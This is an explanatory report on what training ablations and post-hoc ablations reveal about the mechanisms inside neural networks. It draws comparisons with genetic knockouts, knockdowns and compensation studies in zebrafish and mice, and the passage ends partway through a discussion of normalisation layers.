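# What training-procedure ablations can and cannot reveal about learned mechanisms

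## What is a training ablation, and what question does it answer?

A training ablation is an experiment in which researchers change one element of a neural network's training procedure, train a new network, and compare it with a baseline network trained with the unmodified procedure. They might leave some documents out of the training data, remove a layer from the architecture, or add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. Engineers use these comparisons to decide which parts of a design to keep. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, use them as evidence about mechanisms, meaning the internal parts of a model and the steps by which they produce a given behaviour.

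Training ablations give indirect evidence about mechanisms. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. A change to the training procedure therefore affects a mechanism only through everything else the network goes on to learn. Without further evidence, the loss of an ability after retraining doesn't show that the missing element produced it, and the survival of the ability doesn't show that the element was dispensable. Geneticists have had similar trouble with knockouts, organisms that usually develop from the start without a working copy of some gene.

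### How a network learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which are random at first. In each training step, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples and measures its errors with a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It uses the gradient to move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this cycle many times is called gradient descent. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into steps, and the learning rate controls their size. For many language models, the loss measures how badly the model predicted the next word of a text, and Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* puts the number of small adjustments in the trillions.

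Several choices in training are random, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so the same procedure yields different weights with a new seed. Researchers can also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during a run to study how the network changed.

A real training procedure involves many such decisions. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, for example, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) trained ten copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 for 90 epochs (passes through the training set), with a batch size of 256 images and a learning rate of 0.1. A training ablation changes one of these decisions and aims to keep the others fixed.

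### What a transformer contains

Most current language models are transformers, which represent each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, a list of numbers. The vector at each position passes through a stack of layers. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes this running vector, the residual stream, as a shared communication channel. Each component computes something from the current vector and adds the result back. Because components add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a later component can build on an earlier contribution or cancel it.

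Attention heads bring in information from other positions. For the token at position *i*, a head computes a score for every position up to *i*, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of vectors from those positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within a single position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an MLP layer that can combine "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into a representation of the bridge once an attention head has brought them into the same stream. After the last layer, the model converts the resulting vector into a probability for each possible next token.

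Activations are the numbers that a model's components produce on a given input. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. The induction head is a well-known mechanism, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. If a text has already mentioned the Golden Gate, an induction head makes "Gate" more likely after a second "Golden".

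### Two experiments with one name

*Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) traces the technical use of "ablation" to Allen Newell, who proposed removing components from a complex system and observing how its performance changed. In most machine-learning papers, researchers remove the component before training. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes the usual design, in which researchers leave out one component, run everything again, and treat the difference in performance as that component's contribution. The guide warns that this difference holds for one benchmark and does not show that the components are independent. Hütten and colleagues observe that researchers often run these studies to justify a design after the fact, with little interest in the network's internal structure.

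Interpretability researchers more often remove something from a network that has finished training, much as neuroscientists study lesions. Tian (2026) points out in *Beyond receptive fields* that both practices are called ablation, so this report uses two terms. A training ablation changes the training procedure and trains the model again. A post-hoc ablation disables a component of a trained model while it runs, with no further training. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists the common ways to disable a component: replacing its activations with zeros, with their average over many inputs, or with the values from a different input, or adding random noise.

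Training gives researchers more places to intervene. They can change the data. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Qin and colleagues in which the syntactic complexity of the training text determined whether models learned hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts. Researchers can also change the loss, as Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* by penalising or rewarding attention between grammatically related words. They can change the architecture, as Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) did in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*. They trained transformers with and without explicit signals of each token's position, and the models without these signals predicted text worse throughout training. Researchers can also change the optimiser, for instance by adjusting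 its learning rate.

The last option is a hybrid in which researchers can hold an internal activation fixed during training, so that the weights adapt to it. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports fine-tuning a language model (training an already trained model further) with selected internal features held at zero. The proper baseline is the same fine-tuning with those features left free.

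### The two effects as formulas

Let P be the training procedure, s the seed, and T(P, s) the weights that training produces. Let B be a measure of behaviour, such as accuracy on a test. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) sets the matter up in the same way, with one function from training setup to model and a second from model to measured output. If P′ is the modified procedure, then:

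Training-ablation effect = mean over seeds s of [ B(T(P′, s)) − B(T(P, s)) ]

Post-hoc effect = B(T(P, s) with component c replaced) − B(T(P, s))

A negative value means that performance fell. The post-hoc formula applies to one named component in a network trained with one procedure and one seed. The training-ablation formula compares two populations of networks and has no term for a component. A network from the second population may contain nothing that corresponds to component c in the first, or it may have the same mechanism in a different place.

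Scores are averaged over runs because a single score depends partly on chance. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) treats a measured score as one draw of a random variable. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) cites a finding that, on the image benchmark CIFAR-10, some seeds differ by 1.3% in test accuracy under a standard setup. Much of that spread comes from the particular test images, since seeds that do well on one test set do no better than average on another. Using the same seeds in both arms is of limited help, because the same seed no longer yields the same starting weights when P′ alters the architecture. The number of runs matters more.

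Averaging across seeds is also a decision about what needs explaining. Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers who study a phenomenon this way implicitly treat the details of each seed as noise. They find the same choice in data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples that caused a behaviour. One method reshuffles the data and retrains, while another holds the actual run fixed and estimates how each example affected that particular model. The two methods answer different questions, which Biderman and colleagues say papers commonly confuse. A training ablation belongs with the first method, and a post-hoc ablation is closer to the second.

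### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose researchers suspect that a certain mechanism gives a model some ability. They could mean any of three things:

1. This model uses the mechanism.
2. Any model that this training can reach needs the mechanism in order to have the ability.
3. Learning the ability needs the mechanism at some point along the way.

Claim 1 is about one set of weights. Claim 2 covers every outcome of the procedure, so a single model that has the ability without the mechanism refutes it. Claim 3 is about what happened during training, so it can be true even if the finished model no longer uses the mechanism.

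Post-hoc ablation can provide evidence only about claim 1. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) explain that removing a neuron shows how a network trained with that neuron behaves without it, but cannot show whether networks need to learn the property that the neuron has. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction between what a model needs at test time and what it needs during learning.

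Post-hoc and training ablations of the same part can give very different results. Suppose a baseline model scores 90% on a task. Removing part A after training cuts its accuracy to 20%, but new models trained without part A average 88%. The post-hoc effect is −70 percentage points and the training-ablation effect is −2. Both measurements can be correct. With its current weights, the baseline model depends on part A, which supports claim 1, although some of the 70-point drop may occur because later components receive inputs unlike any they met in training. Models trained without part A reach almost the same accuracy, so a good model of this kind does not need that part.

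We still don't know whether the ability needs the mechanism. The retrained models may have built the same mechanism from other parts, and the 88% doesn't show whether they did. Claim 2 is also limited because the retrained models came from P′, not from P. Every run of the original procedure might end up relying on part A because it is the easiest thing to learn, while a slightly different procedure finds another solution. In that case, the result shows that the ability is possible without part A but is little evidence of how often ordinary training would produce such a solution.

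If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the two-point gap could easily be chance. With ten runs per condition, the standard error falls to about 0.45.

The two experiments can give very different results. On simulated genome data, Tian found that removing certain blocks from a trained network reduced performance 8.3 times as much as training a network without them.

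### Reading the two results together

Each experiment can show a drop or no drop, which gives four combinations. None of them has a single reading.

| | Drop after retraining without the part | No drop after retraining without the part |
|---|---|---|
| **Drop after post-hoc removal** | The model uses the part, and training finds no equal substitute. Or both interventions damaged something else that the ability depends on. | The model uses the part, but training finds another solution or rebuilds the mechanism elsewhere. Or the part contributed little, and its sudden removal disrupted other components. |
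| **No drop after post-hoc removal** | Learning needs the part, but running the finished model does not. Or the model uses the part and a backup hides the loss. Or the new procedure made learning harder in general. | The part has no role in the ability. Or it has one, which a backup hides in the finished model and a substitute fills after retraining. |

The rat experiments in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum* (Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky, 2022) provide clear examples of both outcomes in the left-hand column. The researchers taught rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, which took control animals about 18,600 trials on average to master. In untrained rats, they silenced the motor cortex neurons that project to the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in movement. They estimate that they reached only about half of these neurons in the treated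 areas, yet none of the rats met the criterion for mastery within 30,000 trials. Silencing the same pathway after learning had no effect on performance. When the researchers silenced the pathway from the thalamus to the striatum in trained rats, the animals lost the skill and could not relearn it.

The nearest equivalent in networks is an experiment on class-selective neurons, which respond strongly to images of one class, such as cats, and weakly to the rest. Ranadive and colleagues found that in the early and middle layers of a trained ResNet-50, removing the most selective neurons did less harm than removing neurons at random. They then added a term to the loss that penalised selectivity in those layers. A strong penalty lowered accuracy throughout training when applied from the first epoch onward, but barely changed it when applied from the fifth. Further runs narrowed the sensitive period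 to the first epoch.

Networks seem to need selectivity to learn but not to run after training, though the evidence is weaker than it was for the rats. A mild penalty on selectivity made little difference, even when applied from the start of training. When the researchers removed the strong penalty after a few epochs, the networks recovered slowly, over 20 or more epochs. Early selectivity seems to help these networks learn, but the experiments don't show that they cannot learn without it. The strong penalty may also have disrupted other things besides selectivity.

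Backup components make the bottom row of the table hard to interpret. Leavitt and Morcos note that several neurons may share a critical property, in which case removing any one of them does little. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) also describes self-repair, in which later components adjust within the same run of the model and partly preserve the behaviour, so a post-hoc ablation understates the importance of what it removed. *Learning from Negative Examples* reports a possible example. Holding four suspect features at zero while the model ran left an unwanted behaviour at 88%, and fine-tuning with the features held at zero reduced it to 0%. The author's explanation is that redundant circuits compensated during the run. That is plausible, but fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the contrast alone does not prove redundancy.

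A drop in performance after post-hoc ablation can mislead in the opposite direction. Neuroscientists know this problem from comparing sudden inactivation of a brain area with permanent damage to it. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes a songbird experiment in which silencing one forebrain region impaired behaviour only because it disrupted activity in a second region downstream. The behaviour returned once the second region had adjusted, so anyone relying on the first measurement alone would have credited the wrong region.

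### Saphra's case for studying development

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, has argued for several years that finished models are a poor place to look for explanations. Her 2023 essay in *The Gradient*, *Interpretability Creationism*, is named after her term for methods that examine only a model's final state. A structure that looks purposeful may be a side effect of training, or vestigial like the human tailbone. In *Quanta Magazine*, she adds that a causal test at the end of training does not remove this difficulty, because a neuron that ruins a model's French when switched off may simply interact strongly with the rest of the model.

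In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra presents the argument as a grid of evidence. The tawny-flanked prinia is an African bird whose egg markings differ from one individual to the next. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton proposed that these markings help a bird tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. European scientists had taken them for camouflage, based on casual observation. Several kinds of evidence came to support Swynnerton's theory: the parasites' favourite hosts have more individual egg markings than other birds, egg patterns are more elaborate on continents with a longer history of parasitism, and hosts that spread to islands without parasites gradually lose their egg markings.

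Applied to neural networks, the grid looks like this:

| Evidence | From a finished model | From its development |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | The model contains a structure that seems suited to the task. | The structure appears during training shortly before the ability does. |
| Correlational | Across many seeds, models with more of the structure have more of the ability. | Runs that form the structure earlier also gain the ability earlier. |
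| Causal | Removing the structure post hoc changes the behaviour. | Promoting or suppressing the structure during training changes the ability. |

Post-hoc ablations belong in the bottom left cell, and training ablations belong in the bottom right when the change to the procedure acts on the structure itself, as a penalty in the loss can. Leaving out some of the data targets the structure less precisely, so researchers have to check separately what happened to it.

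Saphra's favourite example, class-selective neurons, shows why testing one condition is seldom enough. She says these neurons look essential, although preventing them from forming during training improves performance. Leavitt and Morcos found that reducing selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2% in ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet. In ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, but reducing it nearly to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. Ranadive and colleagues found that a strong penalty on selectivity in the first epoch was harmful. Together, these results support Saphra's broader point better than they support her claim that preventing selectivity improves performance.

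She acknowledges that her programme has practical limits. Companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and researchers even more rarely have access to more than one training run of a large model. Causal claims also require intervening in a run, not just observing it. Some claims don't require the training history. For example, an analysis of a finished model can show that certain neurons activate when a certain property is present. Such methods can establish Claim 1, provided that researchers allow for backups and collateral damage. They can't establish Claims 2 and 3, which concern networks that a different course of training would have produced, because a finished model contains no record of those networks.

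## What did geneticists learn from knockouts that looked normal?

Geneticists find out what a gene does by removing it and looking for defects. A knockout, the counterpart of a training ablation, usually disables the gene from the start. A knockdown leaves the gene intact and reduces its product, often only for a short time. In the 2010s, geneticists realized that the two methods often give different results. Knocking down a gene caused severe defects, yet animals with the same gene knocked out looked healthy. This raised the question of what a healthy-looking knockout shows about a gene.

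### Two ways to take a gene away

A gene is a stretch of DNA, and most genes discussed here carry instructions for a protein. In transcription, the cell copies the gene into a temporary molecule called messenger RNA (mRNA). Structures called ribosomes then translate the mRNA, three letters at a time, into a chain of amino acids until they reach a stop signal. Whitehead Institute's *New insights into a hidden process that protects cells from harmful mutations* explains that cells routinely destroy mRNAs, including faulty ones that could produce damaged proteins.

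Researchers make a knockout by changing the DNA, using tools such as TALENs or CRISPR-Cas9 to cut a gene at a chosen site. The cell often loses or gains a few letters when it repairs the cut. If the number of letters lost or gained is not a multiple of three, the ribosomes read all the later letters in the wrong groups of three. They add wrong amino acids and soon reach a premature stop signal. The change is permanent, and animals can inherit it.

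Most knockdowns act on the mRNA instead. In zebrafish, researchers usually use morpholinos, short synthetic molecules that match part of the target mRNA and block its translation or processing. They inject them into embryos at the one- to four-cell stage. Morpholinos work only in embryos because cells slowly break them down, according to the review *Advances in the Study of Heart Development and Disease Using Zebrafish*. In mammals and flies, researchers more often use RNA interference, in which a short matching RNA causes the cell to destroy the target mRNA. *The neuronal migration hypothesis of dyslexia* (Guidi, Velayos‐Baeza and colleagues, 2018) describes RNA interference as a fast and inexpensive way to lower the amount of a protein in a given cell or tissue.

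Both methods seemed to reveal a gene's function directly. A knockout changes one known place in the genome and a knockdown reagent matches one mRNA, so any defect should come from the loss of that gene or its product. Early results supported this assumption for knockdowns. *Zebrafish as a model for kidney function and disease* describes how Nasevicius and Ekker used morpholinos in 2000 to reproduce the defects of many known mutants.

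Researchers also checked for false results. *Genome-Wide Reverse Genetics Framework to Identify Novel Functions of the Vertebrate Secretome* describes a screen in which 18 of the first 150 genes gave distinct developmental defects. The main criteria were that a defect appeared in more than half of the embryos at a dose of 5 nanograms or less and that it depended on the dose. A second morpholino with an unrelated sequence reproduced 15 of 16 defects. Two unrelated sequences are unlikely to hit the same wrong target, although both could be toxic in the same general way.

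### When the two methods disagreed

Once gene editing made zebrafish knockouts practical, researchers could check the morpholino results. Kok, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Reverse genetic screening reveals poor correlation between morpholino-induced and mutant phenotypes*, reported mutating more than 20 genes, one per line of fish. Only a small proportion of the genes produced defective embryos when mutated. For ten genes, the mutants lacked defects previously reported in morpholino experiments. The team then compared published morpholino defects with mutants from the Sanger Zebrafish Mutation Project, a separate collection, and found that about 80% of the defects were absent from the mutants.

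Incomplete knockouts could have produced the same pattern, so Kok and colleagues examined the mRNA of several mutated genes and, for one gene, the protein. Fish with mutations in either of two other genes failed to form the main lymphatic vessel, which showed that the method could produce clear defects. They judged that leftover gene function and normal mRNA from the mother were both unlikely to explain the healthy mutants. They recommended that zebrafish researchers define a gene's function by its mutants and use a morpholino only after it has reproduced the mutant's defects.

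A year earlier, Law and Sargent (2014) had overturned their own work on the gene *pak4* in *The Serine-Threonine Protein Kinase PAK4 Is Dispensable in Zebrafish*. Their mutants were normal and fertile, even though their morpholinos had caused defects. The morpholino result had even passed a rescue test, in which researchers inject mRNA to restore the missing protein and see whether the defects disappear.

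The 80% figure measures how often the two experiments disagree, but it doesn't show which one was misleading. One possibility is that the gene is dispensable and the knockdown reagent harms the embryo through off-target damage, either by hitting other mRNAs or through general toxicity. The other is compensation, where the gene matters in a normal embryo but the mutant has changed in some way that makes up for the loss of the gene.

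Researchers can separate these possibilities by giving the knockdown reagent to the mutants. A reagent that works only by removing the gene's product should do little to mutants that make no working product, while one that causes damage elsewhere should harm them too. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, describe an early use of this test in mouse cells. Knocking down the gene *Azi1* reduced the formation of cilia, the hair-like projections on cells, but cells from *Azi1* mutants formed cilia normally. The same reagent did not reduce cilia formation in the mutant cells, which was evidence against off-target damage.

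### The *egfl7* experiment

In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) applied the cross-test to the zebrafish gene *egfl7*. Its protein lies in the material around the cells that line blood vessels. Knockdowns in zebrafish, frogs and human cells had caused severe defects in blood vessel formation, but mouse knockouts looked normal.

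The team first made mutants with TALENs. One mutation removed three letters from the gene, so the protein lost one amino acid. Another removed four, which should leave a fragment of 77 amino acids in place of the usual 277. The four-letter deletion halved the amount of *egfl7* mRNA, and cultured cells with this version of the gene contained little or none of the fragment. Yet fewer than 5% of these mutants had brain haemorrhages. Their vessels otherwise looked normal, and they grew into fertile adults. Mutants whose mothers also lacked the working gene did no worse, so normal mRNA from the mother was not protecting them.

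One nanogram of the morpholino reduced the Egfl7 protein by about 80%. Doses of 2 and 4 nanograms also activated the gene *p53*, which is a widely recognised sign of off-target effects, but 1 nanogram did not.

For the cross-test, the researchers crossed fish that each had one working and one mutated copy of *egfl7*, so a quarter of the offspring should have two working copies, half one, and a quarter none. They injected the embryos with 1 nanogram of morpholino, picked out 32 with vessel defects, and only then tested their genes. If the morpholino had harmed all embryos equally, about eight of the 32 would have had no working copy. Only three did, while 12 had one and 17 had two. Two repeats gave similar proportions. At half the dose, one of the 42 embryos with defects had no working copy, compared with eight of the ten that looked normal.

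Most of the damage therefore depended on *egfl7* itself, though the few affected mutants at the higher dose suggest that the morpholino also had some off-target effects. The team also saw vessel defects when they cut *egfl7* mRNA by about 60% using CRISPR interference, another knockdown method, which blocks transcription without changing the DNA.

To find out what protected the mutants, Rossi and colleagues measured more than 6,000 proteins. Only Emilin3a differed significantly between mutants and normal embryos, and it was more than five times as abundant in the mutants. It did not rise significantly after the morpholino. The mRNA levels of three *emilin* genes also rose in the mutants but not after either type of knockdown. Emilins and Egfl7 share a functional region, so an Emilin could plausibly substitute for Egfl7.

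The researchers tested this by injecting Emilin mRNA along with the morpholino. With the morpholino alone, 69% of embryos had no blood flow in the vessels examined. Adding normal *egfl7* mRNA reduced this to 19%, while Emilin2 mRNA reduced it to 37% and Emilin3 mRNA to 35%. The mRNA with the four-letter deletion did not reduce it.

Emilins can therefore partly replace Egfl7 when researchers supply them. Proving that they keep the mutants healthy would still require removing them from the mutants. Rossi and colleagues expect that other genes also contribute. The *pak4* case is another reason not to rely on rescue tests alone, and the cross-test is the stronger evidence here.

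The cross-test could make a morpholino look more specific than it is. Embryos with one mutated copy of *egfl7* also made more *emilin* mRNA, and they were partly protected from the morpholino. If compensation can protect an embryo from the intended effect of a knockdown, it might also protect it from some off-target damage. *Deletion of morpholino binding sites (DeMOBS) to assess specificity of morphant phenotypes* (Cunningham, Bellipanni and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to avoid this problem. The method alters the morpholino's binding site in a noncoding part of the gene, so the gene should keep working and the fish has little to compensate for. If the morpholino still causes defects in these fish, it must be acting elsewhere.

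### How a mutation can raise the activity of related genes

Some compensation works by simple feedback. In mice, the protein RPL22 normally suppresses a related gene, so mice without RPL22 make more of the related protein. El-Brolosy and Stainier point out that a knockdown should trigger such feedback too, because it also removes the protein. For example, expression of the human gene *RBL1* rises after either a mutation or a knockdown of the related gene *RBL2*.

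Emilin levels rose only in mutants, so feedback from the missing protein could not explain the increase. Rossi and colleagues found the same pattern with a second gene, *vegfaa*. Its close relative *vegfab* became more active in *vegfaa* mutants, but not after a knockdown or when they blocked the Vegfaa protein. El-Brolosy and Stainier use the term transcriptional adaptation for changes in RNA levels that result from a mutation rather than from the loss of the gene's function. They considered the damaged DNA and the faulty mRNA as possible triggers.

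In *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019) traced the response to the destruction of the faulty mRNA. They studied six zebrafish genes and four mouse genes whose mutation made at least one related gene more active. When they gave four of the zebrafish mutants normal mRNA for the missing protein, the related genes stayed just as active, so the lack of protein did not explain the response. Damaged DNA alone was not enough to cause it, since two mutations with premature stop signals left mRNA levels close to normal and did not set it off.

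Other experiments tested whether the destruction of mRNA triggers the response. Cells have a quality-control system, nonsense-mediated decay, that destroys mRNAs with premature stop signals. When the researchers disabled a key gene in this system, the mutants destroyed less of the faulty mRNA and the related genes no longer became more active. The researchers also injected normal embryos with RNA that lacked its protective cap, which made it degrade quickly. This triggered the response, but RNA with an added sequence that resists this degradation did not. The response favoured genes with sequences similar to the degraded mRNA. In three lines of mutant mouse cells, at least half of the similar genes became more active, compared with at most 21% of the others.

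If the destruction of mRNA is the trigger, an animal that never makes the mRNA should not adapt in this way. El-Brolosy and colleagues therefore deleted whole genes, or the regions where transcription starts. These mutants often had defects that ordinary mutants lacked. Fish without any *hbegfa* mRNA had slow blood circulation, for example, and fish without any *alcama* mRNA had an elongated heart chamber. For *egfl7*, the outcome depended on how the researchers interfered with the gene:

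| Intervention on *egfl7* | Its mRNA | *emilin* genes | Blood vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morpholino | Present, but cells translate much less of it | No rise | Severe defects |
| CRISPR interference | Falls by about 60% | No rise | Mild to severe defects |
| Four-letter deletion | Cells make it, then destroy much of it | Clear rise | Normal in most fish |
| Deletion of the whole gene | Cells never make it | Smaller rise | Pronounced defects |

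The four-letter deletion and the deletion of the whole gene both leave the fish without a working protein, but their other effects on the cell differ, and this determines whether the fish looks normal. The smaller rise in *emilin* expression after the full deletion also suggests that something besides destroyed mRNA affects these genes.

Cells destroy mRNA in the cytoplasm but transcribe genes in the nucleus. *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* (*Science*, February 2026), again with El-Brolosy as lead author, investigated how the two processes are connected. The team switched off genes across the genome, one at a time, and looked for cells that could no longer adapt. The search led to ILF3, an RNA-binding protein that cells needed for adaptation in a range of cases. ILF3 gathered at the RNAs of the related genes, and artificially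 bringing it to a gene's RNA could raise that gene's activity. Short RNA fragments also activated related genes when introduced into cells, and Whitehead Institute reports that mutations in the matching part of the sequence weakened the response. The team proposes that the fragments guide ILF3 to genes with a matching sequence.

### When compensation is the wrong explanation

On its own, a mismatch between a knockout and a knockdown is weak evidence of compensation. El-Brolosy and Stainier list ten examples from yeast, plants, animals and human cells. For eight of these, they could not name a gene thought to compensate.

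In *Genetic characterization of candidate ecdysteroid kinases in Drosophila melanogaster*, Scanlan and Robin (2024) studied two fruit fly genes, *Wallflower* and *Pinkman*, that they suspected of encoding enzymes that modify the hormones behind moulting. RNA interference against the genes caused defects, and so did cutting them with CRISPR in the body cells of developing flies, but flies that inherited complete knockouts were viable and fertile. They concluded that the defects appeared to come from off-target effects or other artefacts, so neither gene seems essential for development or reproduction.

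False knockdown results can support large theories. RNA interference experiments in rats helped suggest that several genes associated with dyslexia control how young neurons move into place in the brain. This fit the older idea that dyslexia begins with misplaced neurons. Guidi and colleagues reviewed the later evidence, found that it did not support the link, and recommended reconsidering the hypothesis.

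Zebrafish without a working *slc25a46* gene seem to compensate for its loss. *Genetic compensation in a stable slc25a46 mutant zebrafish* (Buglo, Sarmiento and colleagues, 2020) reports that embryos injected with CRISPR reagents had damaged motor neurons, but their descendants with two mutated copies of the gene looked normal. Neither the CRISPR reagents nor a newly designed morpholino damaged motor neurons in these mutants, which argues against off-target effects as the cause of the original damage. The destruction of faulty mRNA, the trigger that El-Brolosy and colleagues found, is an unlikely explanation here because *slc25a46* mRNA had not noticeably fallen. Most of the injected fish died before adulthood, and the researchers could not rule out that the survivors passed on helpful variants of other genes.

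Increased expression of a related gene also doesn't show that it has taken over the lost function. Fernandez-Abascal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation*, compared three mutations of *clh-1*, a chloride channel gene in the worm *C. elegans*. One mutation doubled the mRNA of a related gene, *clh-4*. Another lowered the mRNA of *clh-4* and a second related gene. The third removed a stretch of *clh-1* without creating a premature stop signal, and it left the mRNA of all the related genes unchanged.

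All three mutants were equally insensitive to a touch on the nose, so the extra *clh-4* had no measurable effect on touch sensitivity. Other traits, such as fertility, did differ. Worms with the third mutation produced about 106 offspring each, compared with about 250 for normal worms and 205 and 261 for the other two mutants. Adaptation may have protected fertility but not touch. The mutants aren't strictly comparable, though, because each mutation removes a different part of the gene and the third may leave an altered protein behind.

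Compensation can also depend on the tissue and the stage of development. Mutant mice seem to compensate for the loss of *Azi1* in some cells but not when they form the tails of sperm. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* describes adaptation among a family of genes in human neuronal cells early in their development, but the researchers could not detect it in more mature cells. In *Prevalence of and gene regulatory constraints on transcriptional adaptation in single cells*, Mellis, Melzer and colleagues (2024) noted that no one had yet comprehensively surveyed how often adaptation occurs across the genome in mammalian cells.

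### Removing a gene later

Geneticists can also let an animal develop with a working gene and then delete that gene in one tissue or at a chosen time. Such conditional knockouts change the DNA, as ordinary knockouts do, but the affected cells have less time to adjust. El-Brolosy and Stainier listed several mouse genes for which the conditional knockout did more harm than the germline knockout, in which every cell lacks the gene from conception.

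Mice that lack *Pkm2* from conception are viable and fertile, but cultured connective-tissue cells stopped dividing when researchers deleted the gene. Mice that lack *Sirt1* throughout the body have no obvious liver defects, while mice that lack it only in liver cells develop fatty liver. Mice without *Cd44* have only mild defects, but removing the gene from skin cells alone slows wound healing.

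*Rb1*, a gene that helps keep resting cells from dividing, gives the most informative comparison because researchers studied the same type of cell in both conditions and identified a likely substitute, the protein p107. When they deleted *Rb1* from resting mouse cells, the cells could start dividing again. Cells from mice that had lacked the gene from the start stayed at rest, at least partly because they made more p107.

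The usual interpretation is that a developing animal has time to establish a compensating network, but this fits some cases better than others. Deleting a gene everywhere also changes the signals that a tissue receives from the rest of the body, so the *Sirt1* and *Cd44* results may not be due to timing. Compensation can also happen in less than a generation. Rossi and colleagues saw *emilin* genes become more active in the same embryos they had injected with TALENs. A conditional knockout could trigger the same response if it leaves a faulty mRNA for the cell to destroy. A conditional knockout is a better test of what a gene does in an animal that developed normally, but it does not rule out compensation.

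### What a normal-looking knockout shows

Senior researchers from the Kok and Rossi teams, which had been on different sides of the zebrafish dispute, later helped write *Guidelines for morpholino use in zebrafish* (Stainier, Raz and colleagues, 2017). The paper lists four reasons why a morpholino may cause worse defects than a mutation: off-target effects, compensation in the mutant, a mutation that leaves some gene function, and normal mRNA from the mother that supports the mutant embryo.

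Researchers therefore begin by checking that the knockout worked. A cell can sometimes skip the damaged part of an mRNA, or start translation later, and still make a useful protein. *Fish mutant, where is thy phenotype?* recommends considering incomplete loss of function as well as compensation whenever a mutant looks normal. It also advises making a second, independent mutation when a mutant does show the expected defect, because researchers tend to accept results they hoped for.

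If the protein really is absent, a normal-looking knockout shows that the organism can develop without it, at least for the traits and conditions the researchers tested. The conditions matter because even in yeast, only about 20% of protein-coding genes are essential for growth in the laboratory. The protein may still do something in a normal animal. *egfl7* mutants look healthy, yet an embryo that suddenly loses most of its Egfl7 protein has severe defects. A normal-looking knockout also doesn't prove that the organism changed to compensate for the loss, since a second gene may have been doing the same job all along.

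To claim compensation, researchers need evidence that something changed in the mutant and that this change makes up for the missing gene. They can look for genes or proteins that increase in the mutant but not after a knockdown, then add the candidate to knockdown animals or remove it from the mutants. They also need another way to make the loss of the gene produce an effect. A mutation that prevents the cell from making any mRNA from the gene can help because it removes one known trigger of compensation.

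Knockdown defects need their own controls. For morpholinos, *Consensus guidelines for the use and interpretation of angiogenesis assays* recommends controls that include targeting more than one site, testing a range of doses and running rescue experiments, but warns that no one can completely exclude unspecific effects. Rossi and colleagues add that the dose should stay below both the level that activates *p53* and the level that causes extra defects in mutants lacking the gene. A knockdown that passes these tests can show that a gene matters even when its knockout looks normal.

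## Why do cutting a trained model and retraining it disagree?

Post-hoc ablation and retraining can disagree in either direction. Cutting a part out of a trained network can make it look more important than retraining does if the cut also damages other parts of the network. It can also make the part look less important than it is if the remaining parts compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair.

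### When a cut removes more than the part

Tian ran both tests on the same architecture, with the same data and seeds. The genomes were spliced together from the DNA of two populations. Given a sequence of 4,096 positions, the networks had to predict which population each position came from. The spliced segments were long, so most sequences came entirely from one population.

The network was a stack of nine blocks. Each block used a convolution to combine information from a fixed window of nearby positions, then added the result to a running total. The windows widened from block to block, so the first block covered nine positions and the whole stack covered 2,049. Tian wanted to know how much the eight wider blocks contributed. Because each block only added to the running total, Tian could skip blocks in a trained network without choosing a replacement value.

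On simulated genomes, skipping the eight blocks in trained networks lowered accuracy by 35.1 percentage points, averaged over five levels of difficulty. Networks trained from the start with only the first block scored 4.2 points below the full networks, so the drop in accuracy from skipping blocks was 8.3 times the drop after retraining. On real human DNA from chromosome 22, the drops were 29.2 and 1.8 points, a ratio of 16.1.

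The cause was the normalisation layers inside the blocks, which keep activations within a stable range. For an activation *x* at position *t*, such a layer computes:

z_t = γ (x_t − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a set of activations, and γ and β are learned numbers. In these networks, the set covered the whole sequence, so every position affected the output at every position through μ and σ. A single distant activation has about 0.003% of the influence that x_t has on z_t. But all the other activations together affect z_t exactly as strongly as x_t does, in the opposite direction, because adding the same amount to every activation leaves z_t unchanged.

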